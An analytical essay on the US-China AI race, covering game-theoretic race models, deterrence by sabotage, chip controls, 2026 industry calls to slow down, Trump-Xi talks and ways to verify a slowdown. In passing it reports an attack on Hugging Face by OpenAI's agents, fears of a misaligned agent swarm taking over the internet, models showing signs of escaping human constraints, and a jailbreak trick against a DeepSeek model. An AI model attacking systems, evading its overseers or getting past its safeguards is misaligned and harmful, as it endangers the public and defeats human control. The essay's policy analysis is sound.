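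The table shows the chance of disaster in a few cases, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas. A higher μ means that skill matters more and cutting corners matters less.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (μ) | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
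| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

When enmity is low, though, it can be safer for teams to know everything than to know only about themselves, as in the second row. More teams can also reduce the danger if each knows only its own skill and skill matters a lot, because then only weak teams gamble, and a weak team rarely beats many rivals. The AI industry in 2026 looks most like the last column, since public benchmarks show everyone roughly how close their rivals are.

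The percentages mean little outside the model. It assumes that precautions always slow a team down, although customers may prefer reliable AI. It has only one round, all teams are equally hostile to one another, and there are no regulators, treaties, spies or wars. It also assumes that everyone understands the risk. A team that shared Andreessen's view of extinction would see no reason to slow down to prevent it, so the model may underestimate the danger in this respect. Still, it shows that developers don't have to be foolish or malicious to take a gamble that all of them would prefer to avoid.

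### Would each country stop if the other did?

Race advocates often treat the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does best by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that it is a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers to hold back as long as it expects the other to.

"The Manhattan Trap" starts from assumptions made by advocates of racing, that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage and that governments know it. If so, the paper argues, a race could start a war, and a machine able to defeat any army would be ruinous if it escaped control. If it stayed under control, the few people in charge of it could overthrow American democracy. A government that understood this would prefer that nobody built superintelligence. The paper illustrates this preference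 by scoring the outcomes. Each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

With those payoffs, a government should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will too, so even imperfect inspections could sustain an agreement. But the threshold is this low only because the gap between the illustrative payoffs of 10 and 2 is large. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, the chance that the other government will hold back would have to be better than even.

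Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which racing is rational. Suppose the United States believes there is a 10% chance that it would lose control of a superintelligence it builds, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. If it considers those two outcomes equally bad, it will build the superintelligence, even though it takes the risk to humanity seriously.

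*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which a country gets 4 for racing alone, 3 if neither races, 2 if both do and 0 for holding back alone. It then lowers the payoff from a mutual race to 1 because of the dangers, and the payoff from racing alone to 3 because rivals can steal, copy or sabotage a leader's models. The paper concludes that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. That is true only in the strict sense, because racing still does as well as holding back if the other country holds back, and better if the other country races. The paper's case therefore depends on the claim that cooperation brings benefits of its own, such as joint safety research.

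Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's account of how racing causes harm is more convincing. If AI development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it. Much safety research also involves testing models for dangerous behaviour, which achieves little if the developer won't stop when a model fails for fear of falling behind. Race advocates can reply that safety researchers need powerful models to study and use, so slowing AI slows safety research as well. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this may be true of technical research, but laws, treaties and institutions don't adapt faster just because the models improve faster.

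*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a more detailed model to calculate when self-interest would lead two countries to stop racing. Each country chooses to race or to pause. Racing improves its chance of winning, but a win by racing carries a 15% chance of catastrophe, a figure based loosely on surveys of AI researchers. A country that pauses can still win, but more slowly, and its AI is safe.

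Suppose two evenly matched countries are fairly certain about what superintelligence requires. According to the formulas, each will stick to a joint pause if it thinks a catastrophe would be at least 2.6 times as bad as losing to the other. Below that, both will race. A country will pause while the other races only if it thinks a catastrophe would be about ten times as bad as losing. Between those two thresholds, a joint pause and a race are both stable, and which one happens depends on trust. A pause therefore becomes easier if the countries have less to fear from losing.

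Like most such models, this one treats each country as a single person making a single choice. It also assumes that both governments see the same danger, and that the contest ends when one of them builds superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues think a pause is becoming more plausible because experts and the public increasingly fear losing control of AI. But that fear makes a pause more likely only if the decision-makers in both governments come to share it.

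### War and sabotage

Rendall and colleagues divide the danger of racing into three risks: losing the race, causing a war and losing control of AI. The United States might lose a race it starts, but its advantage in compute makes this the least likely of the three for now.

A race could lead to war in several ways. Armed forces might automate more of their decisions, which would leave less time to think in a crisis. Governments can't count AI capabilities as they count missiles, so each side could enter a confrontation believing it was stronger. A large share of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan, which is already a possible cause of war. A government might also attack to stop its rival from gaining a decisive advantage. Rendall and colleagues doubt that either government takes superintelligence seriously enough to attack a nuclear power over it. They think this could change if one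 side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, proposes using the threat of attack to deter countries from seeking dominance through superintelligence. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If a country sought such dominance, its rivals would disable the project, starting with covert sabotage or cyberattacks and bombing data centres only as a last resort. If every government expected this, none would try, and researchers would have more time to work on safety.

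Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see some value in the idea but raise two main objections. First, sabotage may fail because a well-funded project could use AI to find and repair its own weaknesses. That would leave only the threat of a missile strike on a nuclear power, possibly based on a mistaken belief about what was happening inside a data centre. Second, the arrangement would weaken over time as better algorithms and chips let developers do without enormous data centres that are easy to find. It might work as an emergency brake for a few years, but only a grave emergency would justify the risk of nuclear war.

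### Does a large lead buy safety?

Anthropic argues that the United States should pull further ahead because a close race is more dangerous. If Chinese laboratories are level or only just behind, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments will hesitate to regulate. This is one reason Anthropic wants a lead of a year or two. Aschenbrenner wants the leader to use part of such a lead to work on safety.

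In both models, a lead generally makes the leader more careful. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when everyone knows everyone's skill, the leader takes fewer risks as its lead grows, and none once it is far enough ahead. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a country with a 90% chance of winning if both race or both pause will pause even if the other races, provided that it thinks a catastrophe would be about twice as bad as losing. Its pause lowers the chance of catastrophe to 5%, from 15% if both race, but raises the follower's chance of winning from 10% to 33%. The follower will keep racing unless it thinks a catastrophe would be almost five times as bad as losing, so a lead can also make an agreement between the two harder to reach.

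A lead also matters more if the follower is careless. Anthropic reports that only three of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In American government tests, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of malicious requests when testers used a common trick to bypass safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. These results concern safeguards against misuse and are weaker evidence of which country would be better at controlling a superintelligence.

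Whether building a lead speeds up the race depends on how a country builds it. Suppose that American companies are 24 months from a dangerous system and Chinese companies are 30 months away. If the Americans speed up and reach it in 18 months, they have a year to make the system safe before China catches up, instead of six months. But the dangerous system also exists six months earlier, and Chinese companies that learn from American models will probably reach it sooner too. If export controls instead delay China to 36 months, the Americans get the same year without anyone reaching the dangerous system sooner. Most of what Anthropic recommends would build the lead by delaying China.

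Slowing a rival could still provoke it. Katzke and Futerman argue that a country seeking a decisive advantage can avoid an attack only if its rival doesn't understand the stakes, can't see the project or believes it can still win. A rival that doesn't understand the stakes isn't racing, so there is no need to race against it. A project with vast data centres is hard to hide. And a rival that still expects to win must be close behind, which leaves the leader no time for safety. This is a serious problem for a country that wants a lead large enough to dominate China, but less so for one that wants a lead of a year or two and would leave China's nuclear deterrent intact. So far, export controls have not provoked Beijing into visibly rushing to build superintelligence.

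The argument's weakest assumption is that the leader would use its lead for safety. Rendall and colleagues point out that the Trump administration has announced that it wants global dominance in AI but has shown little concern about misalignment. A lead over China also does nothing to ease the competitive pressure among American companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Congress could ease that pressure by making them all slow down, and a large lead would weaken the objection that regulation helps China. Without such rules, the companies may use up the lead competing with one another.

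### Can talk of a race start one?

What leaders say can decide whether countries race in a trust dilemma, but not in a prisoner's dilemma, where each country races whatever it believes about the other. If American leaders keep saying that the race is on, Chinese leaders may conclude that the United States will never hold back, and so start racing themselves. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call this a potential self-fulfilling prophecy.

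Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh gave this warning in *An AI race for strategic advantage* (2018), more than four years before ChatGPT appeared. They considered the risks of race rhetoric and of an actual race, including weaker safety and governance and a greater chance of conflict, and looked for ways to describe AI development that would encourage cooperation. *Killer Apps* (2019), from the Washington defence think tank CNAS, also argued that the idea of an "AI arms race" was creating new dangers. Even Anthropic, which wants the United States to win, says that "race" wrongly suggests a finish line.

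Ó hÉigeartaigh has since gone further and concluded that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues). Some of these actors may believe the story, and others have a commercial interest in it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agreed in 2025 that no real race to AGI was under way, because governments were investing relatively little in frontier models, researchers still moved between countries, and companies were giving many of their models away.

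That assessment fits the Chinese government's behaviour better than that of Chinese companies, some of which openly pursue AGI. It is harder to show that American rhetoric would push the government into a race, because Chinese leaders rarely explain such decisions in public and American chip controls may alarm them more than speeches do.

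## How has the China argument shaped US policy, and could both countries slow down?

The effect of talk about an AI race is easier to trace in Washington than in Beijing. American politicians have cited China as a reason both to restrict chip sales and to resist regulation at home, and the same argument came up repeatedly in the 2026 debate about slowing AI down.

### From China's 2017 plan to Trump's Action Plan

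In July 2017 China's State Council published a plan for the country to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Congress set up a commission on AI and national security the next year, and in 2019 Donald Trump signed an executive order to promote American AI. The commission, led by Eric Schmidt, warned in March 2021 that China could overtake the United States within a decade.

Joe Biden's administration tried to hold China back and make AI safer at the same time. In October 2022 it restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, a step that Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* calls a "paradigm shift" in export controls. A year later Biden ordered American developers to tell the government about safety tests on their largest models. The United States and China then signed the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledges that AI could do catastrophic harm. Their officials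 met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks, but the Chinese side also used the meeting to complain about American restrictions. That November, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

That same month the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. It wanted Congress to pay for the programme and let the government sign long-term contracts with AI and data-centre companies. The journalist Garrison Lovely objected that the commission had offered little evidence that China's government was racing to AGI. Congress did not create the programme, though a year later Trump compared his Genesis Mission, which applies AI to scientific research, to the Manhattan Project.

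Trump cancelled Biden's safety order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. His administration's AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, published that July, describes a contest for global dominance. Most of it concerns cutting regulation and building data centres faster. But it also backs research into how AI models work internally and government testing of frontier models for national-security risks, so the race framing did not exclude safety entirely.

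The plan also promised stricter enforcement of chip controls, yet that same month the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H20 chip to China. Perry World House's *A Strategy of Extraction* argues that the government is auctioning access to American technology and has no coherent strategy. The Steady State and Jenkins (2026), in *Selling Our Way to National Insecurity*, see a contradiction between talking of victory and helping a competitor catch up. The sales make more sense if the administration sees the race mainly as a contest for markets, in which Chinese customers' dependence on Nvidia is a kind of victory. They are hard to reconcile with a belief that the first country to build superintelligence will rule the others.

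### The fight over state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Supporters such as Senator Ted Cruz argued that differing state rules would slow American companies and help China. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. Several Republicans did not want to override state laws that protected children and musicians when Congress had nothing to put in their place.

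Attempts to revive the ban in that year's defence bill failed, so in December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. States kept legislating. In July 2026 Illinois became the first to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that Congress would not take the lead on regulating AI safety, and warned that losing America's edge over China would be a national security threat.

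### Whose interests does the argument serve?

Scholars of AI ethics have long suspected companies of invoking China to avoid regulation. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argued in its 2023 report *Confronting Tech Power* that talk of an arms race makes large companies look like national champions and regulation look like help for China. In a well-known example from April 2018, a photographer captured the notes Mark Zuckerberg had brought to a Senate hearing. If asked about breaking up Facebook, he was ready to answer that a break-up would strengthen Chinese companies.

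Defenders of the argument reply that the security concern is bipartisan and older than the AI companies' lobbying. The Obama administration stopped Intel from supplying chips to Chinese supercomputing centres in 2015, months before OpenAI existed, because it believed their computers were helping to develop nuclear weapons. Successive administrations justified the later chip controls mainly by the chips' military uses, and Chatham House's *Trump’s AI chip deal with Nvidia and AMD sets a dangerous precedent* (2025) calls those controls "a rare case of bipartisan consensus".

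Companies also draw opposite conclusions from the rivalry. Semafor reported in March 2025 that Anthropic wanted stronger chip controls, while Microsoft and Nvidia did not. A May 2026 opinion column in The Washington Times accused AI companies that fear Chinese competition of "furiously lobbying" to keep American chips out of China. In each case the company's view of national security matched its commercial interest.

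Self-interest therefore can't explain all of the concern about China, but it does explain some of the ways companies use that concern. Chips directly affect how much AI China can build. A law that makes a company publish its safety plan or hire an auditor has much less to do with China, because it would probably delay a frontier developer very little. When a company cites China to oppose such a law, the AI Now Institute's suspicion is reasonable.

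### What Americans say they want

Polls suggest that most Americans put safety ahead of speed, although few pollsters make them choose between safety and beating China. The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, came close to doing so in late June 2024, when it asked American voters how their country should use its advantage in AI. Half wanted to stop any country from building a powerful system, by enforcing safety restrictions and testing requirements. Only 23% wanted to build powerful AI as fast as possible to get a decisive advantage over China. But the first option combined safety with continued American influence, so voters could choose it without accepting that the US would fall behind.

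Between 25 April and 5 May 2025, Gallup asked more directly about trading speed for safety. Of 3,128 adults, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9% wanted the fastest possible development even with fewer rules. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) quotes an AP-NORC poll of October 2026 in which 64% said AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". Neither the Gallup question nor the AP-NORC poll mentioned China. Some of the 80% or the 64% might change their minds if they thought China would take the lead, but these polls can't show how many.

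### How the industry came to ask for a slowdown

On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, counted 1,134 signatories that day, and the total later reached 1,171. Amodei signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, because competition keeps any single company or country from slowing down alone. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

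Amodei (2026) went further on 12 September, saying in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the slowdown should begin. He said this because AI had started to speed up its own development, and because the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face had shown him what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He thought a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour, but that an extra year or two of study now could greatly reduce the risk.

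His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives independent evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so that outsiders can check whether it keeps its promises. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for the others.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of development, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
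3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, to the extent that each side can verify what the other does.

The United States would keep refusing to sell China powerful chips throughout. Amodei also said that if the democracies slow down alone, they should do so only as far as their lead over China allows. That lead is only months, so the second step can provide the year or two he wants only if chip controls also slow China or China agrees to the third step.

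Sam Altman and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, responded favourably. Altman wrote that "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness." In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei about the danger of a commercial race but doubted that the industry should police itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown by every company would help keep Anthropic in front.

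Beijing's objection was similar, except that the leader it had in mind was the United States. Headlines summarized its reply as a charge of Cold War thinking. The commerce ministry itself called the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", as quoted by Stan. A foreign ministry spokesman complained of "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. One Chinese analyst said that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while trying to widen America's lead over it. That accurately describes the plan, although Amodei would say that an authoritarian government leaves him no better choice.

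Trump was no keener to slow down. On 13 September he said the United States was "leading China in AI" and that he wanted to keep it that way. He also said he wanted guardrails, but that the critics' scenarios would not happen.

Later that month he settled for a voluntary agreement with the companies. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that asks for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called it "morally binding". Kanchwala (2026) notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that it creates no legal obligations. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive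 order and industry accord* that the vice president praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them. Amodei signed, but called it only "a start". The accord includes something close to his first step, but does not require any company to slow down.

### What Trump and Xi have agreed

Trump met Xi in Washington in late September 2026 and in Shenzhen in November. The table separates what governments put in writing from what leaders and officials said, and includes Biden's last meeting with Xi for comparison.

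| Meeting | In writing | In speeches and remarks |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Both governments' accounts: humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | |
| Washington, September 2026 | White House fact sheet: a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, to meet by November; a channel for communicating about AI incidents; both countries to call AI "super intelligence" | Xi: AI should always be under human control |
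| Shenzhen, November 2026 | China's account: AI should be kept "always under human control" | Trump: some "joint guardrails" are needed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent: humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI |

None of these documents limits how fast either country develops AI. The incident channel is the most practical result, because a government that sees a runaway cyberattack could ask whether the other side ordered it before deciding how to respond. But it is unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to disclose, as Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. A week after the White House issued the fact sheet, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) described Trump as still unwilling to cooperate more closely.

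If both governments confirmed it, Bessent's claim about military decisions would be the most important commitment in the table, because it covers far more than nuclear weapons. Voice of America did not find it in any written statement released after the Shenzhen talks. Trump gave no details of the joint guardrails. Bloomberg reported that he told foreign leaders on 19 November that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

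### Does China think AI is dangerous?

A mutual slowdown is possible only if Chinese leaders fear AI itself as well as the United States. They have said for years that AI carries risks. Xi told the Politburo in April 2025 that those risks were unprecedented, and a framework issued under China's internet regulator that September discussed loss of control over AI. On 3 November 2026 China's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards for the whole life of an AI system.

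An essay that month in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, was much blunter. It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language about existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

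Statements like these are easy to make, and a country that is behind has an obvious reason to want the leader to worry. But the Party uses Qiushi to explain its thinking to its own officials, so the essay is better evidence than a diplomat's speech to foreigners. When China complained in September, the Global Times argued that no winner could escape AI's risks, and directed its criticism at American attempts to keep China behind. That position leaves more room for negotiation than Andreessen's view that the danger of extinction is imaginary.

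### What could each side check?

An agreement also has to last even if each side suspects the other of cheating. Compute is the easiest part of AI development to inspect, because training a frontier model takes huge numbers of chips and a lot of electricity. Satellites can find data centers without anyone's permission, but they reveal much less about what is inside. The high end of Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia was about four times the low end, and photographs can't show whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

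Checking whether both countries are keeping to an agreement to slow down requires cooperation. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes one method. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, and the developer would keep a record of the whole training run. Inspectors would then repeat small parts of the run to check that the recorded training produced those snapshots. Governments would also have to track chips from the factory onwards, or a developer could cheat by using untracked chips.

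Limits on automated AI research would be harder to verify than limits on the size of training runs. A data centre running thousands of automated researchers looks much like one serving millions of customers, and a better algorithm can come out of fairly small experiments. Amodei's embedded evaluators could tell the difference. But China would have to let foreigners into Moonshot and DeepSeek, and the United States would have to let people Beijing trusted into OpenAI and Anthropic. Both governments would worry about spies, because someone who sees enough to verify a training method may also see enough to copy it.

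Verification doesn't have to be perfect, though. Suppose both countries agree to develop AI at half their normal speed, but China secretly continues at full speed from three months behind. It would close the gap by one month every two months, and so catch up after six months. If it started a year behind, it would need two years. A larger American lead gives inspectors longer to detect cheating, which is a good reason for American negotiators to want a large lead, but also a reason China might refuse the deal.

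### Why would Beijing accept second place?

Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not agree to any limit on the pace of AI development that makes it permanently second. They say the United States should therefore be prepared to threaten to throttle China's AI progress, and to use that threat to get a mutual deal. Amodei, by contrast, would keep export controls in place while talking to China. If Washington will never relax them, it can only offer to slow its own AI development in return for China slowing down.

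That has some value if Chinese leaders believe the Qiushi essay, but the type of limit matters. If both countries halve their speed, China stays as far behind in ability as it is now, but needs six months instead of three to reach the present American level. If both instead agree on a ceiling on ability, China can catch up with the United States. Beijing would therefore prefer the ceiling and Washington the speed limit. A compromise might put a ceiling only on the most dangerous abilities, such as fully automated AI research, and let the two countries compete below it, though each would still suspect the other of preparing to exceed it first.

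American leverage is also uncertain. Beijing has turned away hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips that Washington was willing to sell, so an offer of more chips may not tempt it. A threat to slow China down is believable only if the United States enforces its export controls. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* finds the United States wavering in December 2026 between strict enforcement and deal-making, with something in between as the most likely outcome.

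The United States would also have to bind its own companies, and it currently has no federal law that could do so. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposed legislation that would require testing, audits and embedded evaluators, and limit how quickly AI could improve itself. Without such a law, an American president could promise Xi a slowdown but would have to rely on companies' voluntary restraint to deliver it.

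For these reasons, a general slowdown looks unlikely soon. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, sees a better chance of cooperation on the most dangerous risks. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026) that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes aggressive joint action very difficult. Neither country would have to give up its place in the race to keep AI tools for making pathogens away from terrorists, or to promise in writing to report an AI system that had escaped its operators' control. Such a promise could also give the new incident channel a defined purpose.
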